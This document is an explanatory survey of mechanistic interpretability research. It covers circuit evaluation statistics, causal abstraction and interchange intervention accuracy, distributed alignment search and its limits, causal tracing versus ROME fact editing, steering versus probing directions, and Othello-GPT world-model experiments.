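An evaluator who compares many circuits and reports the best one needs a further correction. The simplest is to divide δ by the number of circuits, so with 30 circuits and an overall error rate of 5%, each circuit gets a rate of 0.17%. To compare two circuits, Asiaee recommends testing both on the same inputs and interventions and putting the limits on the difference in their scores. This would suit the small differences in Q between the circuits that Geng and colleagues discovered. It would not resolve the conflict between zero ablation and resampling, because each ablation method defines a different θ.

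The method also lets an evaluator focus on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. The evaluator draws some tests from the original distribution and others from these interventions, then weights each result by the intervention's original probability divided by its new one. Suppose one intervention makes up 1% of the original distribution, and the evaluator devotes 30% of the tests to it and draws the other 70% from the original distribution. It then makes up 30.7% of all tests, and each of its results gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.03. Every other result gets a weight of about 1.43. The weighted average still estimates the original θ.

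In Asiaee's experiments, this targeted sampling was no faster than ordinary sampling. One experiment used simplified versions of an image classifier. Establishing that a poor simplification scored below 70% took a median of 118 tests over five runs when the sampling adapted to earlier failures, and 88 when it was random. Confirming that a good simplification scored above 90% took 3,800 tests with adaptive sampling and 1,217 with random.

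## High-level models of a network: interchange interventions

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. To explain the computation, researchers propose a high-level model, a small causal model whose variables have a clear meaning. For example, a high-level model of a network that adds three numbers might first compute S = a + b and then add c. This model has five variables (a, b, c, S and the total), while the network may have thousands of units.

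The structural Hamming distance (SHD) and the structural intervention distance (SID) compare two graphs over the same variables, so neither is defined between a network and a high-level model with different variables. We can't say whether the network has the arrow from S to the total until we specify which units represent S. Even then, the edges need not correspond. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a fully connected network can have a high-level model with only a few arrows. The units that represent S may receive signals from c, as long as the information about c in those units doesn't affect the total. An edge count would treat the connections that carry those signals as errors.

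### Alignments and swaps

An alignment links the two models. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of units, and gives a rule τ that translates the activations of those units into a value of the variable. It can leave some units out. The high-level model H is a causal abstraction of the network L under this alignment if, for every input x and every intervention I on the aligned units,

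τ(result of I in L on input x) = result of τ(I) in H on input τ(x).

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the high-level model with it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that any circuit is an abstraction of itself, so meeting this condition doesn't guarantee a useful explanation.

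Researchers test an alignment with interchange interventions, which add a prediction to activation patching. They copy the activations aligned with a high-level variable from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. They make the same swap in the high-level model to predict the network's output.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. It measures intervention success directly, but only for the swaps the evaluator tries. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the high-level model's output, not its variables, mechanisms or graph.

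### Inputs that separate two models

Two high-level models can get the same score if the tests don't distinguish them. For example, one model might store a + b and then add c, while another stores b + c and then adds a. The base input is (1, 2, 3), and the test swaps the stored sum.

| Source input | Prediction if the network stores a + b | Prediction if it stores b + c |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 |
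| (4, 5, 7) | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 |

Geiger and colleagues use the first source input to explain the method. The result from this input supports both models equally, because a and c each rise by 3 between base and source. With the second source input, an output of 12 supports the first model and an output of 13 supports the rival.

If the network stores a + b, the rival is right only when a and c change by the same amount. For random digits from 0 to 9, this happens in 6.7% of pairs. But the rival would have an IIA of 100% if the evaluator chose only such pairs. Tasks with few possible answers separate models less well, since a wrong model of a yes-or-no task can be right half the time by chance.

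The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses inputs chosen to avoid this problem. To answer a multiple-choice question, a language model might first store the position of the right option and then look up its letter. Suppose the base question has options labeled A to D, and the source question has options labeled W to Z, with the second one correct. Swapping in the source's position should produce B, the second letter in the base question. Swapping in the source's answer letter should produce X. If both questions used the letters A to D, both swaps would produce B.

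### Distances for an approximate match

IIA gives every mismatch the same weight, much as SID does. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, instead measure how far apart the two models' results are. For models with the same variables, they choose a distance d between states and take the worst case:

d_max(M₁, M₂) = max d(state of M₁, state of M₂),

where the maximum runs over all allowed interventions and all background conditions. For a network L and a high-level model H, they compare the two routes in the definition of abstraction:

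d_τ(L, H) = min max d(τ(result in L), result in H).

The maximum again runs over interventions and background conditions, and the minimum runs over the ways of matching the two models' background conditions. The distance is zero exactly when H is an abstraction of L.

Suppose a network adds three digits correctly except when the stored sum a + b is 18, in which case its total is 1 too low. Only 9 + 9 gives 18, so with random source inputs the IIA is 99%. If we measure distance by the error in the total, d_τ is 1. If the total were 10 too low instead, the IIA would still be 99%, but d_τ would be 10.

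Beckers and colleagues also define versions for uncertain conditions. One averages the error over background conditions but keeps the worst intervention. Another measures the probability of an error above a chosen size. A third covers high-level interventions that someone could carry out in several ways, and weights each way by its probability. For example, heating a room to 70°F could in theory mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do that. Interchange interventions deal with the same problem by using only activations that real inputs produce.

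The same paper compares these distances with SHD and SID. Like SID, these distances compare the effects of interventions, but they also cover interventions on several variables at once, account for the size of errors and allow the two models to have different variables.

SID counts wrong adjustment formulas, but Beckers and colleagues describe it as the number of cause-and-outcome pairs for which two models predict different distributions. For the earlier drug models, B = A + noise and B = −A + noise, SID is 0, while their description would give 1. Beckers and colleagues' own distances are more like Peyrard and West's interventional distance, which averages over interventions and requires both models to have the same variables.

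### Learning the alignment

Early studies tried many groups of units by hand and assumed that each high-level variable had its own group. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example where this fails. A small network computes whether two inputs are both 1:

- h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂
- h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂
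- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means yes

The network gives the correct answer for all four inputs. Suppose h₁ represents x₁, the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If h₁ takes its source value while h₂ keeps its base value, both inputs should count as 1, so the answer should be yes. But h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the output is −0.26, which means no.

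Each unit mixes the two inputs, because the weights rotate them by 20°. Rotating the hidden values back by 20° gives two new coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first of these and then reapplying the rotation gives 0.08, the correct output. The network does have the proposed structure, but in directions that don't line up with its units.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically:

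1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions to swap.
2. Start with a random rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations.
4. Copy the chosen dimensions from source to base, rotate back, and finish the base run.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the error.
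6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other pairs of inputs.

When DAS swaps a single dimension, it uses the earlier formula for patching along a direction and learns the direction from data. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that training keeps both models fixed and changes only the alignment between them. By contrast, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains the network to match a high-level model. A later version of DAS, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap.

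Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true. The table gives the highest IIA for a network with 16 units per layer.

| Variables in the high-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the first pair is equal | 90% | 56% | 50% |
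| The identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

All three high-level models solve the task, so ordinary accuracy couldn't distinguish them. Interchange intervention accuracy is highest for the model that checks both pairs. A search over groups of units reached only 60% for that model, so it would have missed the match. The figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat optimistic.

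Even a perfect IIA can be misleading about what a network has stored. In a second experiment, BERT, a language model from 2018, had to decide whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. DAS found a perfect match for a variable that records whether the original word implies its replacement, as "taxi" implies "car". But the researchers could split the same activations into two parts that represented the two words separately, with an IIA of up to 98%, which showed that the network had stored the pair of words rather than the relation between them.

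### Causal variables in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with several other methods on five tasks. One learns which units to swap. Another learns which features of a sparse autoencoder to swap, where the autoencoder is a separate network that represents activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation vector. The table gives the average IIA over layers for Llama-3.1 8B, with the best layer in brackets. It omits the indirect-object task, which uses a different score and model.

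| Task | Variable | DAS | Selected units | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Answer letter | 88% (99%) | 85% (100%) | 74% (94%) | 68% (100%) |
| Science questions | Answer position | 74% (84%) | 69% (82%) | 55% (67%) | 47% (72%) |
| Colour questions | Answer position | 77% (91%) | 66% (73%) | 58% (65%) | 46% (68%) |
| Two-digit addition | Carried 1 | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) | 38% (55%) | 35% (45%) |
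| Facts about cities | Continent | 75% (83%) | 68% (80%) | 64% (72%) | 53% (62%) |
| Facts about cities | Country | 58% (64%) | 53% (59%) | 50% (57%) | 47% (53%) |

DAS has the highest average in every row, partly because it is the only method that learns its directions from the high-level model's predictions. Autoencoder features did no better than ordinary units.

Swapping the whole vector in its best layer scores 100% on the answer letter, slightly better than DAS. But copying the whole vector also copies the answer, so this score gives little evidence about which part of the vector holds the answer. The whole-vector swap does worse on the answer position, where the test requires changing the position without copying the source's letter.

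No method found convincing evidence of a carried 1. On Gemma-2 2B, the scores were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may encode it in a way that rotations can't isolate. A competition later in 2025 seemed to favour the second explanation, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that methods with non-linear components improved substantially on the track's baselines. But a more flexible alignment could also raise IIA without finding anything the network uses.

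### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem has no limit. If the alignment can be any reversible function, then any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for that task perfectly. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
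- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why this works. Suppose the network stores a + b, but someone wants to show that it stores b + c. Every input produces different activations, so a flexible function can identify the input from them. It can relabel the activations as the value of b + c plus enough other information, such as a and b, to identify the input. Swapping in b + c = 12 from (4, 5, 7) gives the combination b + c = 12, a = 1, b = 2. No real input has these values, because c would have to be 10. The function can therefore convert the combination into any activations that make the network output 13, which is what the false model predicts. If a combination matches a real input, the network gives the right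 answer because it solves the task.

This proves that a perfect alignment exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignments of increasing complexity. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, as in the earlier study. With non-linear alignments, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The finding that the variables are in the first layer thus depended on allowing only rotations. The most complex alignment also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

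The effect was stronger with indirect object identification (IOI), tested on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm for this task stores the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear alignments matched the algorithm to models of every size, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on all of them before any training. The two smallest models had lower IIA when fully trained than when untrained.

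These experiments go beyond the proof, which applies only to networks that solve the task. They also show a practical limit, since even the non-linear alignment stayed near 50% for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity. Further tests suggested that the trained function was too simple for that algorithm, because the information seemed to be present in the activations.

### Many perfect explanations

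Limiting the alignment to groups of units doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Logic gates can compute XOR in different ways, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for only the first being true and only the second being true.

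The researchers first looked for circuits and found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from candidate algorithms. They tested only two and found 159 ways to align them with the network at an IIA of 100%. Both algorithms had perfect alignments, so the researchers couldn't use IIA to determine which one the network used or where it was implemented.

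As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates.

These networks are tiny and compute simple functions, so the counts can't be carried over to language models. The researchers did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

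Having several explanations may be acceptable for some users. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that works for that purpose. But a perfect IIA covers only the interventions the evaluator tested. Two explanations that agree on all of those could still disagree about another, and then the choice between them matters. *PLOT* (2026) similarly says that a high IIA supports an alignment for the tested pairs but doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

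### Simpler alignments, new inputs and random networks

One response to the unrestricted-alignment problem is to allow only rotations or other linear functions. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear alignments roughly followed the model's own performance on IOI as training progressed, while the most complex alignment had nearly perfect IIA throughout. This suggests that the IIA of linear alignments depends more on what the model has learned. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear alignment could miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers have debated the same question about probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations, without resolving it.

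Linear alignments can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one added unit that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Let g be the gender unit, with invented values of −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and let n be the verb direction, with −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". "The man next to the counter" gives (g, n) = (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). If we replace the first sentence's component along the direction halfway between g and n with the second sentence's, the first sentence's values become (0, 1). The verb changes to "are", as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural.

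In this example, an ordinary test would catch the mistake because the unaltered model still outputs "is" after the sentence about the woman. A false match is harder to detect if the high-level model also predicts the right answers on ordinary inputs. The researchers used DAS with linear alignments slightly more flexible than rotations, and found parasite features in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The model normally uses the direction that changes the output here, unlike the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described.

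Testing on new inputs is another safeguard, but it can fail if those inputs reuse elements of the training data, such as names. The non-linear alignments scored over 80% and 100% on random networks even though the test inputs were not in the training data. When the IOI test used names that never appeared in training, the IIA was low because the alignment had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule. The private test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark therefore uses new names and objects for the IOI task.

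A comparison with random networks shows how much of a score comes from the search itself. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2023, using rotations on networks with random weights, which got 50% on the task with two pairs of objects. DAS could not raise the IIA above chance when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure, but the result also means that a high score in a very wide layer needs to be compared with the score from a random network of the same width.

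Comparing networks with different abilities can also help. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on difficult questions about whether one sentence implies another. BERT got 88% of them right and partly matched the high-level model, while an older type of network got 46% right and didn't match it. Comparing a trained network with a random or weaker one may still miss a parasite feature, because the trained network can contain directions that make the false match possible and that the other network lacks.

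## Locating a fact and editing it

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has stored that fact somewhere in its weights. Someone who wants the model to answer "Paris" instead could look for the layer that supplies the fact and edit that layer. Such an edit directly tests whether a score for where a network computes something predicts the effect of changing the network there.

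### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find such layers:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
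3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activation at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word). Measure how much of the lost probability returns.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and token.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the recovery as a share of the loss:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

In the Space Needle example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring a layer raised it to 50%, the tracing effect would be 54%.

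Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLPs. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy the facts to the end of the prompt.

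### The weight edit

They used this result to justify an editing method, rank-one model editing (ROME). ROME treats a weight matrix W in one MLP as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v = Wk, which holds facts about it. An edit takes three steps:

1. Run the model on short texts that end with "Space Needle" and average the signals that enter W. The result is the key k*.
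2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes its predictions after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k* into v*, with as little effect as possible on other keys:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new W by k* gives exactly v*. If C is the identity matrix, the output for another key k changes by (k*·k)/(k*·k*) times the change for the Space Needle, so the edit also affects keys similar to k* but not keys at right angles to it.

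Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. Every edit made the new answer more probable than the old one, and 96.4% also did so on rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, the true answer was more probable than the false one on 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. Averaged over facts, edits to the middle layers generalized best, which agreed with the tracing results.

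### Tracing scores against edit success

An agreement between averages doesn't show that tracing can find the best layer for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and 652 facts that it already knew. They traced each fact through the MLPs, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and then edited it separately at each of nine layers. Their main measure of intervention success was the rewrite score,

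(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer.

At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also calculated how much of the variance in edit success they could explain from the layer, the tracing effect or both:

| Measure of edit success | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
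|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite score, on the edited prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase score, on rephrased prompts | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighbourhood score, for leaving similar subjects alone | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The 94.7% figure overstates how much the choice of layer usually matters. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the figure mostly reflects failed edits at that layer. The high scores at the other layers also left little variation for tracing to explain. The paraphrase score varied much more within layers, but tracing alone explained almost none of that variation either.

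Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing is more useful for other kinds of edit. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and restoring the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy. A fourth edit, "fact forcing", trains the model to give the true answer despite a noisy subject, so it has the same input and goal as tracing. Among 20 combinations of task and editing method, the largest gain came from fact forcing with five layers fine-tuned, where adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 63.4% to 66.6%. For ordinary edits with the same method, it rose from 77.5% to 77.7%.

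A fact might also be spread over so many layers that every edit reaches part of it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing still added only 0.2 points.

### Why both findings can be true

Tracing restores an activation in a damaged run, while an edit changes weights in a normal run. Suppose three layers add 1, 4 and 1 to the model's margin for "Seattle" over "Paris", and noise removes all three contributions. Restoring the second layer recovers 4 of the 6 units, so tracing correctly identifies it as the main source. But an edit to any of the three layers changes the answer to "Paris" if it lowers the margin by 10.

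Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that, because each layer adds to the residual stream, a strong edit in one layer may override information from others. They did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete because later layers also depend on the output of earlier ones. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact, which would make the exact layer unimportant for editing.

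Tracing was more helpful for choosing the token. On average, ROME works better at the subject's last token, where tracing found a strong effect, than at other tokens.

### Choosing layers by trial edits

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose layers, as *Moir* (2026) does for six language models. But the result can depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports tracing peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris.

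Agreement between tracing and edit success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked words. The rank correlation between the two across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

A simpler way to choose a layer is to test edits at each one. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited 10% of the facts in each dataset at every layer, then used the best-performing layer to edit the other 90%. That layer was often the best one for those facts too, or very close to it. Using one fixed layer also worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. On the hardest dataset for GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy was 82.6% with the best fixed layer, 89.0% with the best layer for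 each fact, and 68.9% with the layer chosen by tracing.

To avoid the cost of trial edits, Datta and colleagues score each layer L by

Σ ∇_L loss(old answer) · ∇_L loss(new answer),

where the sum runs over sample facts and ∇_L is the gradient with respect to that layer's weights. The score is high when the same weight changes would make both answers more likely. Like the edit, it involves the weights and the new answer, neither of which enters a tracing score. Layers chosen this way improved rewrite accuracy over tracing by up to 19.2%, and accuracy on rephrased prompts by up to 24.9%. The average gain was smaller. Across three editing methods on GPT-2 XL, the overall score rose by 1.9%.

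Tracing is still a better way to choose layers than some defaults. In Datta and colleagues' tests, it beat choosing at random. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a model that handles images and text, edits to traced layers scored 75.0 on a detailed test of generalization, compared with 70.9 for edits to the last three layers, though they did slightly worse on the matching test for unwanted changes.

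### Editing the lookup instead of the output

After an edit changes the answer to one prompt, other prompts may still retrieve the old fact. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) therefore tested in *Mechanistic Unlearning* whether understanding the mechanism better makes edits more durable. Earlier research had described factual recall in two stages. MLPs look up facts about the subject, and later components extract the fact the prompt asks for. Methods such as causal tracing score components by their effect on the output, so they can favour the extraction stage.

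Guo and colleagues looked for the lookup stage in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly, a sign that the model was adding the information there. Then they fine-tuned only those MLPs to change the sport the model gave for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters in components chosen by tracing, and also the whole model.

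On multiple-choice questions about the athletes, models with edited lookup layers chose the new answer most often, ahead of models edited at any other location by more than 40%. The researchers also retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This retraining brought back up to 63% of the forgotten answers in models whose edits were guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% in models with edited lookup layers. Edits guided by output-based methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

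Guo and colleagues also found that probes could still read the old sport from early layers after edits to the components selected by tracing. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have that problem, but the relearning advantage comes from one task. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most localizations performed about equally well, though editing the lookup layers worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions. On a broader set of facts, relearning recovered almost nothing, whichever components they had edited.

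Nobody knows exactly where these models store their facts, so such experiments can compare edits but can't check the locations. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a testbed in which researchers choose the storage location before training the model on the data. Reported edit success rates should also be read with care, because *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that they fall sharply under conditions closer to real use.

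### Detecting a concept and producing it

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by steering, which adds a direction to its activations while it runs. They often choose a direction that detects the concept well. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For detection, they measured the area under the curve (AUC). For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings.

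| Source of the direction | Detection AUC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main direction of differences between pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
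| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Ranking by detection puts 11 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. The probe detects concepts about as well as ReFT-r1 but steers less than a fifth as well. Choosing autoencoder features by detection raised their AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly. ReFT-r1 did best because its training included the steering task, although asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

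A direction that detects a concept well can have little effect on the output when used to intervene. Suppose a concept raises one activation by 1 and another by 0.2, but only the first affects the output. For reasons unrelated to the concept, the first varies with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.2. The best linear detector divides each activation's difference by that activation's variance, which gives the direction (0.25, 5) and puts almost all the weight on the second activation. For normally distributed activations, its AUC is 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the mean difference (1, 0.2). But a push of length 1 along the detector's direction moves the first activation by only 0.05, while the same push along the mean difference moves it by 0.98.

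Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a series of directions running from a detector like this one to the mean difference. They adjusted the strength of each push so that all directions disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best detecting ones. For truthfulness, the best detector steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, but an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. That gain shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text for detection and steering.

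### Scoring features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate these two roles in autoencoder features. They first list the 20 words that a feature's direction most strongly favours when projected onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the words that most activate the feature which appear on this list. The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes a listed word more likely:

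output score = P(with steering) − P(without steering), where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) · probability

Here the rank and probability belong to the highest-ranked listed word after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

One feature responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strengthening it eventually makes the model repeat "school". Another feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it makes the model write coherent sentences about hair. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few features had both.

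On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The filter also removes concepts, so the higher averages cover fewer of them, and it doesn't help someone who needs a removed concept. Still, the output score predicts steering, just as trial edits predict later edits, because both measure the result of the planned kind of intervention on a small scale.

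More recent work supports choosing features by more than their activations. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found that, in models trained to have readable units, edits caused the least collateral damage at units that were rarely active and switched on sharply. Units whose output translated into a recognizable word were, if anything, worse places to edit.

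It is still hard to predict when localization will help with more complex behaviour. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections to fix AI agents' failures across five model families. The researchers fine-tuned either all layers or only those that causal tests had identified. For a Qwen model, the localized version had 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million. Localized editing worked in some cases but not others. The researchers proposed two rules for predicting when it would work, one based on the depth of the strongest causal effect and the other on how far the agent's decisions were entangled with its writing style. Both rules failed on new model families.

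## World models: board states, street maps and agents

Keeping track of the board helps a network continue a list of board-game moves legally. A network that does this has at least part of a world model, an internal representation of a system's state and how that state changes. Some researchers use the term only for the state, and others only for the rules by which it changes.

Researchers test for a world model in three ways. In decoding, they train a probe to read the state, such as the position of each piece on a board, from the network's activations. In structure matching, they check whether the network's outputs are consistent with the true states and the moves between them. In intervention, they change the state inside the network, or the course of events outside it, and check whether the next outputs fit the change. Only the third test measures intervention success directly, so the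 first two are useful to the extent that they predict it.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not the colour of each disc, because a disc can flip several times.

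Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves, and never gave it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, the championship version's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time and the random-games version's 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

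They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes on the random-games version were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, compared with 26.7% for an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% for the untrained network. The high error on the untrained network shows that this more flexible probe could not work out the board there from the moves by itself.

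To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. Give the network a partial game and choose a square to change.
2. Adjust the activations at the latest move until the probe reads the changed board. Start at a middle layer and repeat the adjustment in each later layer, since later layers also draw on unedited activations.
3. Count the legal moves on the changed board, take the same number of the network's top moves, and add up the moves that are wrongly included or missing.

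After the edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 with no edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59. No training game contained those boards, so the network must compute its moves at least partly from the edited squares. These edits take their new values from a probe, whereas interchange interventions take them from another input.

Li and colleagues' linear probes did poorly because of how the board was labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than black or white, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Let m be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m ·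 t = 1, but no linear function of m and t equals that product, so a linear probe for colour can fail on a network that represents the board perfectly.

The new directions also made editing simpler. Adding a single direction to the activations in each layer was enough to flip a disc, and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors. However, accurate decoding didn't always lead to an equally effective edit. Linear probes could also read which discs had just flipped, with an F1 of up to 97%, but removing that signal only lowered the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

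The decoded board is also only part of the mechanism. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, and it does so more often towards the end. Editing the board still works in those positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suspect that several circuits run in parallel, some needing only part of the board.

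*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the decoding evidence to other networks. It trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled boards.

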